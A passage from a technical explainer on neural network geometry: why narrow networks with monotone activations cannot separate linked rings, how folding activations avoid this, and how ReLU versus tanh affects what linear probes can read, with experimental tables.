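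## Two linked rings that a narrow ReLU network cannot separate

In the XOR example, changing the directions of a layer's weights was enough to make a hidden attribute linearly readable. But for some pairs of classes, no weights can separate the two perfectly if every layer is narrow and the activation function is monotone. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) proves this for two interlocked rings. The network receives the three coordinates of a point and has to identify which ring the point lies on. Every layer has three neurons, and there can be any number of layers.

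### The rings and their linking number

The two rings are circles of radius 1:

- first ring: (cos t, sin t, 0)
- second ring: (1 + cos s, 0, sin s)

Here t and s run from 0 to 2π. The first ring lies flat around the origin. The second stands upright and passes through the origin, so it goes through the hole of the first. The rule "second ring if x is above 1" correctly classifies the whole first ring and half of the second, which is 75% of points. A linear probe on these coordinates can therefore beat chance, and the theorem rules out only perfect separation.

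The linking number measures how many times one closed curve winds around another. To calculate it, give each ring a direction of travel, look at the pair from some viewpoint and find the places where one ring passes in front of the other. A crossing counts as +1 if turning the front ring's direction anticlockwise by less than 180 degrees gives the back ring's direction, and as −1 otherwise. The linking number is half the sum of these values.

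From above and slightly to one side, the first ring looks like a circle and the second like a thin ellipse that crosses it twice. The second ring is in front at one crossing and behind at the other. Both crossings have sign −1, and the linking number is half their sum, which is −1, or 1 if one ring's direction is reversed. If the second ring lay on top of the first, it would be in front at both crossings and the signs would cancel.

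The linking number is always a whole number, so it can't change gradually as the rings move or change shape. It can change only when one ring touches the other.

### Why no depth is enough

Suppose a network of this kind separated the rings perfectly. The rings would lie on opposite sides of a plane in its last hidden layer. Each ring could shrink to a point on its own side without touching the other, and two separate points have no crossings, so the linking number at that layer would be zero. The rings also could not have shared a point at any earlier layer, because identical activations produce the same output. But Ren and Lim show that no step in the network can change the linking number from ±1 to zero without making the rings meet.

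If a layer's weight matrix is invertible, it can only stretch, shear, rotate or mirror the space, and the biases only shift it. These operations preserve the linking number, except that mirroring reverses its sign.

Weights that are not invertible flatten the space along some direction v, so points that differ only along v land on the same point. Suppose the flattened rings didn't meet. In the original space, the second ring could then slide any distance along v without touching the first, because any two points that touched would also coincide after flattening. Once the second ring was far enough away, a plane would separate the two, and their linking number would be zero. But the rings start with a linking number of ±1, and sliding without touching can't change it, so the flattened rings must meet.

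For the ReLU, let every pre-activation z slide in a straight line to its clipped value:

(1 − u)·z + u·ReLU(z), with u going from 0 to 1.

A point on one ring and a point on the other differ in at least one coordinate. For example, if their values in that coordinate are −2 and −1, applying the ReLU gradually brings them to −1 and −0.5 halfway through, and both reach 0 only at the end. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the lower value stays lower until the end, and the rings can't touch before then. They could touch at the end only if the ReLU mapped a point from each ring to the same place, which would make perfect classification impossible. Otherwise the linking number stays the same.

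The linking number is therefore still ±1 at the last layer, but it would have to be zero for the rings to be separated. Extra layers only repeat the same steps, so the network cannot separate the rings at any depth.

The argument uses only the fact that ReLU preserves order, so it applies to every continuous monotone activation function, including leaky ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. Olah's *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) argued that separating linked rings requires a fourth dimension, but its proof relied on invertible layers and so excluded ReLU. Yang's *Dimensionality reduction and width of deep neural networks* (2025) gave a separate proof that covers ReLU by treating it as the end point of a continuous flow.

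The same obstruction exists in other dimensions. In a plane, a point inside a ring is linked with it, as in the BlueDot network's dartboard arrangement. Two closed shapes can have a linking number in d dimensions if their dimensions add up to d − 1. A linking number of zero doesn't guarantee that the network can separate the shapes. Some entangled curves, such as the Whitehead link, have linking number zero, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

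### Folding instead of clipping

The absolute value isn't monotone. It sends −2 to 2 and leaves 1 where it is, so the two numbers change order. If −2 slid continuously to 2, it would pass through 1 on the way. But the network computes only the final values, so a fold like this can take one ring through the other without merging them.

Ren and Lim use folds and shifts to separate the rings in three dimensions. With the axes named as above, the steps are as follows:

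1. Replace x with |x|. The first ring becomes (|cos t|, sin t, 0). The second doesn't change, because its x is never negative.
2. Replace x with 1 − x. The rings are now (1 − |cos t|, sin t, 0) and (−cos s, 0, sin s).
3. Take the absolute value of all three coordinates, which gives (1 − |cos t|, |sin t|, 0) and (|cos s|, 0, |sin s|).

The sum x − y + z is now at most 0 on the first ring and at least 1 on the second, so a threshold at 0.5 separates them. The first fold unlinks the rings by moving the left half of the first ring onto the right half. To slide there, the point (−1, 0, 0) would have to pass through the origin, which is on the second ring.

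A residual block, meaning one with a skip connection, can fold using only ReLUs:

|x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x).

With an outgoing weight of 1 instead of 2, the block would output just ReLU(x), so doubling that weight turns clipping into folding.

GELU can fold without a skip connection because its output rises on both sides of its minimum. The preceding weights and bias only have to scale the data into the range around this minimum. Swish, also called SiLU, has a similar dip at an input near −1.3.

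Attention, the part of a transformer that mixes information between words, can also produce an approximate fold, because it outputs a weighted average whose weights depend on the input. Ren and Lim feed in the same number x twice, with different position markers. With the weights they choose, the output is x + sigmoid(−25x − 3.5), which is 0.62 at −0.2, 0.03 at 0 and 0.20 at 0.2. The output is V-shaped only near zero, so the data has to be scaled to fit that range.

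A fourth neuron in each layer removes the obstruction even with ordinary ReLUs. Keup and Helias (2022) explain why extra dimensions help in *Origami in N dimensions*. If the data fills every dimension of a layer, clipping merges points. But a ReLU can bend a flat sheet of data into an unused dimension without merging any points, and a flat boundary can then separate part of the sheet's interior from the rest. Their network with one layer of three neurons separated a disc from the ring around it, recovering 100% of the disc and 96.8% of the ring. The pair of opposite neurons in the four-point example did the same with a line, bending it at its middle.

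### What trained networks achieved on the rings

Ren and Lim thickened the rings slightly, sampled 3,000 points from each, and kept a fifth of the points for testing. They trained width-3 networks with ReLU and with GELU at twelve depths from 3 to 20 layers, 30 times each, for up to 800 passes through the data. In a second experiment, *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* compares plain ReLU networks with residual ones at depths 3 to 8. The table gives test accuracies in percent, and its ReLU results come from the first experiment.

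| Depth | ReLU, mean | ReLU, best | GELU, mean | GELU, best | Residual, mean | Residual, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.3 | 92.8 | 89.3 | 92.9 | 97.5 | 100 |
| 5 | 77.1 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 100 | 98.5 | 100 |
| 8 | 63.1 | 92.6 | 91.1 | 100 | 97.5 | 100 |
| 12 | 57.7 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 100 | not tested | not tested |
| 20 | 50.3 | 54.4 | 52.8 | 90.1 | not tested | not tested |

No plain ReLU network got past 92.8%, while some GELU networks and some residual networks at every tested depth reached 100%. This fits the theorem, but the averages are less clear-cut. A typical GELU network reached about 90%, below the best ReLU networks, so training doesn't always produce a fold even when the activation function allows one. At depth 20, ReLU and GELU networks both scored close to chance, which must be a training problem, because the linking argument is the same at every depth. The residual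 networks did best on average, but each of their blocks contains two layers, and skip connections also make training easier.

The theorem rules out 100% accuracy on the complete rings, but it doesn't set the limit near 93% that Ren and Lim describe as a topological ceiling. *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* (Kim, Min and Park, 2023) proves that width 3 is enough to make the average error of a ReLU network as small as desired on a bounded region of three-dimensional space. *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (2025) extends this kind of result to tanh, sigmoid and leaky ReLU. A narrow network can therefore correctly classify all but an arbitrarily small part of the thickened rings, and it could then get all of a few thousand test points right.

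It can do this by misclassifying a short arc of one ring. The rest of that ring is an open curve, which the network can pull away from the other ring. Misclassifying 2% of one ring would lower accuracy by only one percentage point. Olah predicted in 2014 that networks would do this, stretching the tangled parts as thin as possible. The 93% is therefore the best result that this training procedure found, and better training might raise it.

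Ren and Lim tracked the smallest distance between the rings through a network of each kind, starting from 0.83. In the ReLU network it fell to 0.06 after the first layer and to 0.00 after the second, so the rings had collided. In the GELU network the linking number was zero after the first layer, with the rings still 0.11 apart, and later layers widened the gap to 1.41. In the residual network the gap grew to 3.73. They also trained a residual network with two neurons per layer on a disc inside a ring, and its first block learned a close approximation of the fold |x|.

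### Linked spheres and wider layers

The results are less clear-cut in higher dimensions. Ren and Lim linked two ordinary spherical surfaces in five-dimensional space and trained networks with five layers of five neurons. To make the task harder, they placed up to 50 separate copies of the linked pair in the same space. The table gives the best test accuracy, in percent, from 100 training runs.

| Linked pairs | ReLU | ReLU with skip connections | GELU | Swish |
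|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| 10 | 87.9 | 85.4 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| 50 | 80.2 | 80.9 | 84.8 | 84.3 |

With one pair, plain ReLU did better than Swish, although only Swish can fold. Ren and Lim suggest that the region a monotone network has to get wrong takes up a smaller share of the space in higher dimensions. With ten pairs or more, GELU and Swish were three to five points ahead of plain ReLU. Skip connections gave no such advantage, and with ten pairs they did worse than plain ReLU, which the theory doesn't predict. A network this small may have too few neurons and layers for so many folds.

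An experiment on width supports this. In theory, a network needs a width of at least 8 to perfectly separate ten linked pairs of three-dimensional spheres in seven-dimensional space. But the mean accuracy of ReLU networks was 87.9% at width 7 and 86.7% at width 8, then rose gradually to 95.4% at width 14 and 99.6% at width 35. If the linking obstruction had been the main limit at width 7, adding one neuron per layer should have helped noticeably. Width evidently helps in other ways too, such as by making training easier.

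### Looking for links between classes of photographs

Ren and Lim also looked for linked classes in CIFAR-10, where each image consists of 3,072 numbers. They reduced the images to the three directions of greatest variation, connected neighbouring images of the same class into loops, and calculated the linking numbers of loops from different classes. They repeated this eleven times with randomly altered copies of the images. Of the 45 pairs of classes, 27 were linked in more than 70% of the runs. Deer and dogs were linked in 91% of the runs, and frogs and ships in 18%.

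They then trained image networks in which no layer was wider than the input. Without skip connections, networks with the three non-monotone activation functions reached 90.1% to 90.8% accuracy at telling deer from dogs, while those with the four monotone ones reached 87.4% to 89.6%. ReLU and leaky ReLU both scored 89.6%. There was no clear difference on frogs and ships, but accuracies were already near 98%, which left little room for one. With skip connections, the non-monotone functions lost their advantage on deer and dogs.

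This pattern is what the theory predicts, but it is weak evidence that linking was the cause. Deer and dogs also look more alike than frogs and ships, which could explain the pattern without linking. On birds against deer, GELU's lead over ReLU was largest, at 6.5 percentage points, for the images nearest to a detected link. There were only 31 such images, so the lead amounts to about two images. Links also appear easily when image data is projected onto three dimensions. In a control experiment, random projections produced links in 31 to 43 of the 45 pairs, while projecting onto the directions of greatest variation produced them in 21.

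Two loops can be linked only in three dimensions. In the 3,072-dimensional pixel space, two classes can have a linking number only if their dimensions add up to 3,071. Researchers commonly assume that natural images vary along far fewer dimensions than that. If so, the theorem doesn't apply to these classes in pixel space, even if their three-dimensional projections look linked. Ren and Lim call the evidence correlational and make no claim about linking in the full pixel space.

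### Wide networks and leaky slopes

Most large networks avoid the obstruction in more than one way, because they have wide hidden layers and skip connections, and many use GELU or a similar function. The BlueDot network has neither skip connections nor GELU, but it was wide enough to avoid the obstruction. Its country texts lay in the middle of a plane, and at least 16 neurons in the next layer responded to their position. Ren and Lim point out that wide models still contain narrow steps, such as the projections inside a single attention head. These steps would cause the obstruction only if the classes were linked within the narrow space, and even then a skip connection might carry the information around it.

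Nobody has shown that linking limits a large model in practice. Olah, who later studied the internal workings of neural networks, wrote in the online discussion *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025) that he had made little progress with topology in a decade of work and that studying linear representations had been more successful.

The theorem shows that a leaky slope cannot fix every failure of linear readability. Leaky ReLU is strictly monotone, so in a width-3 network with invertible weights, no two points merge, and every layer determines exactly which ring a point came from. But the rings also stay linked at every layer, so no linear probe can separate them perfectly.

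A leaky slope helps with the different problem in the four-point example, where the pre-activations held a linear copy and the ReLU set it to zero. A probe on the pre-activations can distinguish the two cases. If the probe succeeds there but fails after the ReLU, a small slope for negative values could have kept the linear copy. If it already fails on the pre-activations, there was no linear copy to keep, and the network needs either a fold or more neurons to create one.

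## Small networks trained with ReLU or tanh

The theorem about linked rings limits what a narrow network can compute, whatever its weights. Training sets those weights, and the activation function affects the result because its slope scales the gradients. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, trained small networks with ReLU or tanh and probed them for attributes that the task didn't need. During training, these attributes became easier to read in ReLU networks and harder to read in tanh networks, although both solved the task. In the BlueDot puzzle, by contrast, a ReLU hid an attribute that the network had to output.

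### Four clusters and three groupings

Alleman and colleagues generated four clusters of inputs by drawing four random centres and adding normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. They trained a network with one hidden layer and a single output to separate clusters 1 and 2 from clusters 3 and 4. Training never rewards the network for the other two ways of pairing the clusters, which are 1 and 3 against 2 and 4, and 1 and 4 against 2 and 3. All three groupings are linearly readable from the input because the centres are random points in a space with many dimensions. The experiment tests which groupings remain linearly readable in the hidden layer.

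Alleman and colleagues trained only the incoming weights and fixed each neuron's outgoing weight at +1 or −1. Training the outgoing weights as well gave essentially the same results. During training, they fitted a linear probe for each grouping and averaged the results over 20 networks. The trained grouping became more readable with both activation functions. The untrained groupings were readable throughout training in both kinds of network, but they became more readable with ReLU and less readable with tanh.

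The difference has to come from the weights the network learns with each activation function. From the forward pass alone, we would expect the opposite result, because tanh can be inverted and ReLU can't.

### How zero gradients make neurons specialise

For a neuron with incoming weights w and activation function f, one step of gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to

Δw = Σᵢ εᵢ · f′(w·xᵢ) · xᵢ,

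where εᵢ is the error on input i multiplied by the neuron's outgoing weight. Each input pulls the weights towards itself or pushes them away, depending on the sign of εᵢ, and the slope f′ sets how strongly. As in the four-point example, an input that leaves a ReLU neuron negative has no effect on its weights, so the neuron learns only from inputs that already activate it.

As a simplified case, suppose the four centres are at right angles to each other and have length 1, and there is no noise or bias. Training on input i then changes the neuron's pre-activation only at cluster i. Because the neuron has an outgoing weight of +1, training moves its incoming weights towards the centres of clusters 1 and 2 and away from those of clusters 3 and 4. Alleman and colleagues assume that the errors are equally large for all four clusters, which is reasonable because the task treats them alike. The table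 shows the neuron before training and after the errors at each cluster have added up to 2.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation before training | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| ReLU: pre-activation after training | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| ReLU: activation after training | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tanh: pre-activation after training | 1.35 | 1.02 | −1.02 | −1.35 |
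| tanh: activation after training | 0.88 | 0.77 | −0.77 | −0.88 |

The ReLU neuron was initially active for clusters 1 and 3. Training on cluster 1 kept increasing the neuron's response to that cluster, while training on cluster 3 lowered the pre-activation there until it reached zero. Clusters 2 and 4 had no influence, so the neuron ended up responding only to cluster 1. The gap between its activations for clusters 1 and 2, which belong to the same class, grew from 0.5 to 2.5. The length of the weight vector, which determines how much input noise reaches the neuron, grew only from 1 to 2.6, so the gap also grew relative to the noise.

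The tanh neuron's slope is never zero and is largest near a pre-activation of zero. Cluster 2 therefore contributed to the gradient from the start, while cluster 1 contributed less as its activation approached 1. The gap between the two clusters fell from 0.92 to about 0.1, leaving an activation that mostly reflects the class label.

Leaky ReLU lies in between. With a slope of 0.1, the neuron's pre-activation for cluster 2 would have risen only from −0.5 to −0.3 by this point.

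The ReLU neuron's pre-activation for cluster 2 is still −0.5 after training, so a large enough bias would make it visible again. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes the same effect in small networks with ReLU outputs. In all 100 networks of one type, a suppressed input still raised the pre-activation of its own output, and shifting the bias could expose the score that the ReLU had clipped.

### What the whole layer gives a probe

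Neurons start with different random weights, so they specialise on different clusters. In the simplified case, a ReLU neuron with an outgoing weight of +1 ends up responding to both clusters of its class (1 and 2), only one of them, or neither, depending on which ones activated it at the start. Neurons with an outgoing weight of −1 do the same for clusters 3 and 4. A probe can then separate clusters 1 and 3 from 2 and 4, a grouping the network wasn't trained on, by adding the activations of the neurons for clusters 1 and 3 and subtracting those for 2 and 4.

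Nearly all neurons in the tanh layer end up close to the same pattern or its negative. Alleman and colleagues observed that the incoming weights of tanh neurons turned towards the label direction, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, wherever they started. Some ReLU neurons did the same, while others strengthened their initial preference for one cluster of a class over the other.

Much of the loss in the tanh network therefore happens before the activation function. If every neuron's weights point along the label direction, the pre-activations no longer distinguish clusters 1 and 2, and an invertible function can't restore the difference. In the table, the gap between the two clusters' pre-activations falls from 1 to 0.33, and tanh then shrinks it to 0.1.

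In the specialised ReLU layer, a probe for the trained label can work less well on clusters it wasn't fitted to. Suppose the layer has six neurons, one for each cluster and one for each class, and each has an activation of 1 when it responds. The direction from cluster 3 to cluster 1 and the direction from cluster 4 to cluster 2 both lead from one class to the other, but their cosine similarity is only 0.5. This similarity is the abstraction score, which Alleman and colleagues call the parallelism score. A probe that uses the first direction separates clusters 1 and 3 by a score difference of 4 but clusters 2 and 4 by only 2, so with noise it makes more mistakes on clusters 2 and 4. In the tanh layer, the abstraction score is close to 1 and the probe transfers almost perfectly. Alleman and colleagues measured higher abstraction scores and better transfer in tanh networks. They add that a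 layer that represents only the label may be a worse starting point for a new task that needs other attributes.

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) derives a similar difference for very wide networks, where ReLU makes the abstraction score depend more on the inputs and less on the targets.

### Separability and noise

The clusters in this task were easy to divide into the two classes. Alleman and colleagues varied how easy this was with a parameter δ. At δ = 1, the four cluster centres are equally far apart. At δ = 0, they are the corners of a square and each class takes two opposite corners, which makes the task XOR.

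The outcome measure was target alignment, the correlation between a table of how similar each pair of inputs is in the hidden layer and a table of how similar their labels are. With XOR, target alignment was low for both activation functions, because the two class means coincide and the label direction therefore has length zero, leaving the weights no direction to align with. Once δ passed a small threshold, the hidden layers of the tanh networks largely stopped reflecting the arrangement of the inputs and reflected the labels instead. In the ReLU networks, target alignment rose gradually, and the input arrangement was still clearly visible in part even at δ = 1.

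Training noise had a similar effect on tanh networks. They switched rather sharply from representing the labels to preserving the input arrangement once the noise passed a threshold, which was higher when the classes were easier to separate. The tanh result therefore depends on more than the activation function, and with noisy or barely separable classes, a tanh layer can look much like a ReLU layer.

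ReLU networks changed less, but moderate noise made them more aligned with the labels. The weight update may explain this. If noise spreads the neuron's pre-activations for cluster 2 around −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16% of the samples land above zero and pull the weights towards cluster 2. Alleman and colleagues followed individual neurons and found that without noise, a strong enough initial preference within a class always survived, while with noise, some of these neurons switched to the label direction. Target alignment fell again at very high noise. They don't explain this drop, but they suspect that the weights start to pick up other directions in the input.

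### Clipping on one side or on both

ReLU and tanh differ in two ways that could matter. Near zero, where most neurons start, tanh is almost linear and ReLU has a kink. At the extremes, tanh levels off on both sides and ReLU on only one. Alleman and colleagues separated these explanations with two altered functions, which they tested on tasks with 32 clusters:

- **ReLU with a ceiling:** min(max(z, 0), 1) keeps the kink at zero but levels off on both sides. Target alignment was almost identical to that of tanh networks.
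- **Shifted ReLU:** max(z + b, 0) moves the kink away from zero and still levels off on only one side. When the straight part of the function included zero, target alignment rose modestly.

So the behaviour at the extremes matters more. The first function clips negative values exactly as ReLU does, yet its networks came out like tanh networks, so clipping alone can't preserve the input arrangement. Preserving it also takes unlimited growth on the positive side, which lets a cluster that already activates a neuron keep changing that neuron's weights. With a ceiling, this change stops once the neuron's output reaches 1, and noisy samples from the other cluster of the same class have time to influence the weights too. Without noise, as in the table's example, cluster 2 would have no such influence because its gradient would still be zero.

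### More labels, more layers and photographs

With two outputs, the neurons specialise differently because of their outgoing weights as well as the random starting values of their incoming ones. Alleman and colleagues gave the four clusters the label pairs (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), leaving the XOR of the two labels as the only untrained grouping. If a neuron has positive outgoing weights to both outputs, the first cluster pulls its incoming weights towards it during training and the last cluster pushes them away. For the middle two clusters, the errors from the two outputs cancel. A tanh neuron then has activations in a pattern like (1, 0, 0, −1), which is a weighted sum of the two labels and contributes nothing to a linear probe for XOR. In a ReLU neuron, the negative side stops growing once it passes zero, so the pattern is closer to (1, 0, 0, 0). A linear probe can read XOR by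 combining this neuron with one that responds only to the last cluster. About half the ReLU neurons, those with outgoing weights to both outputs, came to respond mainly to a single cluster.

Alleman and colleagues then generated random tasks with 8 or 32 clusters, varying the number of labels from one to one fewer than the number of clusters. As they made the arrangement of the inputs more like that of the labels, target alignment always rose more steeply with tanh than with ReLU. The abstraction score was high only when there were few labels. Transfer between clusters mostly rose and fell with the abstraction score, but in several cases the score differed greatly while transfer differed little.

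They also trained networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers on 32 clusters and five labels that no linear probe could read from the input. In the easier version, each label depends on a nonlinear combination of only two input dimensions. In the harder version, each label depends on all five underlying attributes, such as whether an even or odd number of them are true. Target alignment rose from layer to layer, while similarity to the input arrangement fell. In the last layer, tanh networks were again more aligned with the labels than ReLU networks, especially on the harder task.

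To test photographs, they grouped the ten classes in each of two similar datasets, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, into five pairs and gave each pair one label. They trained a small image network and ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with skip connections. The differences between activation functions went in the same direction in every case but varied in size. These experiments are weaker evidence about untrained attributes, because none of the reported measures (alignment, abstraction, transfer and test accuracy) directly shows whether a probe could still tell apart the two classes within a pair.

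### When ReLU networks also lose untrained attributes

Later work shows that the ReLU result depends on how the network is trained. In *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared error and weight decay (a penalty on squared weights). They assume that the inputs either have no particular arrangement or are already aligned with the labels. They prove that, under these conditions, a ReLU network with the lowest possible loss maps all inputs with the same labels to a single point, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, could tell clusters 1 and 2 apart.

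Weight decay favours sharing a neuron between clusters because sharing lowers the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the network needs a total output of 1 for clusters 1 and 2, whose centres are at right angles. If each cluster has its own neuron, with incoming and outgoing weights of 1, the squared weights add up to 4. A single neuron that responds equally to both clusters can produce the same outputs with a sum of only 2.83. The weight update that Alleman and colleagues analysed does not include weight decay, so it does not favour the shared neuron.

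Wang and colleagues prove that the abstraction score reaches 1 for ReLU, and for tanh as the layer becomes very wide. However, each ReLU neuron responds to one value of one label, while tanh neurons generally mix several labels. The proof does not apply if the part of the input unrelated to the labels is stronger than the related part. It also covers only networks at the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach, although gradient descent did produce abstraction scores near 1 in the simulations.

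In deeper networks, *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026) found the order of the activation functions reversed. It measured how much the last hidden layer's activations vary within classes, divided by how much they vary between classes. After training with cross-entropy and then squared error, this ratio fell below 0.01 in ReLU and leaky ReLU networks but levelled off between 0.03 and 0.08 with tanh and GELU. ReLU networks with three or fewer hidden layers also levelled off in that range. With cross-entropy alone, the ratio stayed above 0.076 for 600 passes through the data, even though training accuracy had reached 100% after 10. Alleman and colleagues used cross-entropy and mostly one hidden layer, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Even when the ratio is low, a linear probe may be able to read an attribute the network wasn't trained on, because it can use very small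 differences if there is little noise.

The specialisation can also disappear without weight decay. In *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) analysed ReLU networks trained without it, starting from very small weights. They assume that the dot product x·x′ is positive for any two inputs from the same class and negative for any two from different classes. They prove that the activations for each class then end up on a single line from the origin, so activations within a class can differ only in their distance from the origin.

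The overlap between inputs explains the difference from the four-cluster case. If x₁·x₂ is 0.5 instead of 0, each update from cluster 1 raises the neuron's pre-activation for cluster 2 by half as much as for cluster 1. A neuron that starts with pre-activations of 0.5 for cluster 1 and −0.5 for cluster 2 reaches 1.5 and 0 once updates have raised the first by 1, and from then on cluster 2 also contributes to the updates. Zero gradients keep a neuron specialised only if updates from the inputs that activate it don't raise its pre-activations for the other inputs above zero.

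How far the weights move during training also affects what a linear probe can read. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) varied this movement with a scale factor and found that the classes the network was trained on became easier to separate as the hidden layers learned more. If the hidden weights barely move, neither the specialisation of ReLU neurons nor the drift of tanh neurons would have much effect.

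### Recurrent networks that must ignore an attribute for a while

In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) found the opposite difference in recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step. The networks received a motion signal, a colour signal and a cue indicating which of the two should determine the choice between "left" and "right". Tolmachev and Engel trained 100 networks of each type and analysed the 50 best. The ReLU networks retained only a limited trace of the irrelevant signal, while the tanh networks suppressed it much less.

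The task partly explains the contrast with the four clusters. A signal that is irrelevant on one trial decides the answer on another, so the network can't let its incoming weights for that signal fade. It has to switch the signal off temporarily, which clipping makes possible. In the ReLU networks, the cue inhibited the neurons for the irrelevant signal, which kept their activity low. In the tanh networks, the cue pushed those neurons towards their upper limit, where further input hardly changed their output.

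When Tolmachev and Engel made the irrelevant signal stronger than it had been in training, it overcame the inhibition in the ReLU networks and biased their answers. The tanh networks' answers didn't change, because the stronger signal only pushed already saturated neurons further into saturation.

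## Why probes transfer better from pre-activations than from activations

The small tanh networks had higher abstraction scores than the ReLU networks, but training had also given them different weights, so the comparison doesn't show what the activation function itself does to the score. In July 2026, Yang, Saxe and Latham worked out this effect for very wide layers by comparing the score just before and just after the activation function, with the weights held fixed. They found that ReLU and a function much like tanh both tend to lower the score. A probe that has to work in a context it wasn't trained on should therefore do better on pre-activations.

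### The abstraction score and the error of a transferred probe

Yang, Saxe and Latham use images of squares and circles that are either red or blue. The attribute is shape and the context is colour. Subtracting a layer's average output for red circles from its average output for red squares gives the shape direction for red images. The same subtraction for blue images gives a second shape direction, and the abstraction score α is the cosine similarity between the two. The score is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and negative if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

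*Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (2022) describes the score as a measure of how consistently a layer or brain region encodes a variable across contexts. In *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025), networks with a higher score tended to do better at identifying shapes in images unlike their training data.

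Suppose a researcher trains a probe on red images, using the red shape direction as its weights, and applies it to blue images. Its error is then approximately

error ≈ Φ(−α · d / 2σ),

where d is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, σ is the standard deviation of the probe's scores among blue images of one shape, and Φ is the same function as in the formula for GELU. The score matters because only the part of d that lies along the red direction, αd, helps the probe. At α = 0 the error is 50%, and at negative scores the probe does worse than guessing.

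The formula assumes that the probe's scores are normally distributed and that its threshold is halfway between the two blue averages. A researcher may have no labelled blue images to adjust the threshold with, so the real error can be higher.

We can also split the two directions into a part S that they share and a part I that reverses with colour, so that the red direction is S + I and the blue one is S − I. If S and I are perpendicular, as the theory assumes, the score is

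α = (|S|² − |I|²) / (|S|² + |I|²).

On average, red squares and blue circles lie on one side along I, and red circles and blue squares lie on the other. This split is the XOR of shape and colour, so an activation function that makes the XOR easier to read from a layer can also make the shape direction depend more on colour.

### Two small layers with opposite results

Let s be 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and c be 1 for red and −1 for blue. A layer has two neurons with pre-activations s + 2c and s − 2c.

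| Image | Pre-activations | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (3, −1) | (3, 0) |
| Red circle | (1, −3) | (1, 0) |
| Blue square | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Blue circle | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |

Before the ReLU, the shape direction is (2, 2) for both colours, so the score is 1. After the ReLU, the direction is (2, 0) for red and (0, 2) for blue, so the score is 0. A probe trained on red images reads only the first neuron, which outputs zero for every blue image, so the probe doesn't transfer to blue images and can only guess their shape. Shape is no less readable after the ReLU, though. The two activations add up to 3 for squares and 1 for circles, so a probe trained on both colours makes no mistakes.

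Different weights and biases can give the opposite result. If the pre-activations are s + 2 and sc − 2, the shape direction is (2, 2) for red images and (2, −2) for blue ones, which gives a score of 0. Only the second neuron's response to shape depends on colour, and its bias of −2 keeps its pre-activation negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. The shape direction is then (2, 0) for both colours, and the score is 1.

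So a ReLU can raise or lower the score in a layer whose weights and biases are specially arranged. The theorem of Yang, Saxe and Latham applies to layers with many neurons and no such arrangement.

### The attenuation theorem

The theorem states that

α after = A · α before, with A between 0 and 1.

A positive score can therefore stay the same or fall, but it can't rise or become negative. A negative score moves towards zero, which would make a probe that is worse than chance less bad. The factor A depends on the activation function and on how similar the layer's pre-activations are for different inputs. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

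- The layer is infinitely wide. Each neuron's pre-activations across the inputs are an independent draw from the same normal distribution with mean zero.
- There are two yes/no attributes, and all four combinations are equally common.
- The similarity between two different inputs depends only on which attributes they share, and the list of pre-activations has the same length for every input.
- The activation function is erf or leaky ReLU with a slope from 0 to 1, which includes ordinary ReLU. Erf is an S-shaped function that levels off on both sides, like tanh.

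The proof uses the similarities between inputs. Write r₂ for the cosine similarity between the pre-activations of two images with the same shape and colour, r_s if they share only their shape, r_c if they share only their colour, and r₀ if they share neither. Multiplying out the two shape directions gives, for classes with many images,

α = (r_s − r₀) / (r₂ − r_c).

In a very wide layer, the activation function turns each similarity r into a new one, g(r). For ReLU,

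g(r) = [√(1 − r²) + (π − arccos r) · r] / π,

which can also be written as a series:

g(r) = 0.318 + 0.5r + 0.159r² + 0.013r⁴ + …

The constant term cancels when one similarity is subtracted from another, and the term in r leaves the score unchanged. Yang, Saxe and Latham prove that replacing every similarity with its square, cube or any higher power can't increase the size of the score. The series has no negative coefficients, so the mixture of these terms can't increase it either.

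They prove the theorem only for erf and leaky ReLU and conjecture that it holds more widely. At least part of the conjecture follows from their argument. A standard expansion of functions of a normal variable shows that, for any activation function, the coefficients of this series are squares, so they are never negative. Therefore, under the same assumptions, GELU can't increase the size of the score either.

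The two small layers show why the first assumption matters. In the layer where the ReLU raised the score, one neuron was always positive and the other always negative, so their values did not come from the same distribution. The BlueDot network's third layer doesn't fit the assumption either, because 53 of its neurons are nearly always negative and 11 are often positive.

### A worked example with ReLU

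Suppose the similarity is 0.9 for images of the same class, 0.5 for images that share only one attribute, and 0.1 for images that share neither. The score before the activation function is (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 1. The table gives the similarities and the score after ReLU and two leaky ReLUs.

| | Before | ReLU | Slope 0.1 | Slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes shared | 0.9 | 0.910 | 0.908 | 0.902 |
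| One attribute shared | 0.5 | 0.609 | 0.587 | 0.522 |
| No attribute shared | 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.316 | 0.154 |
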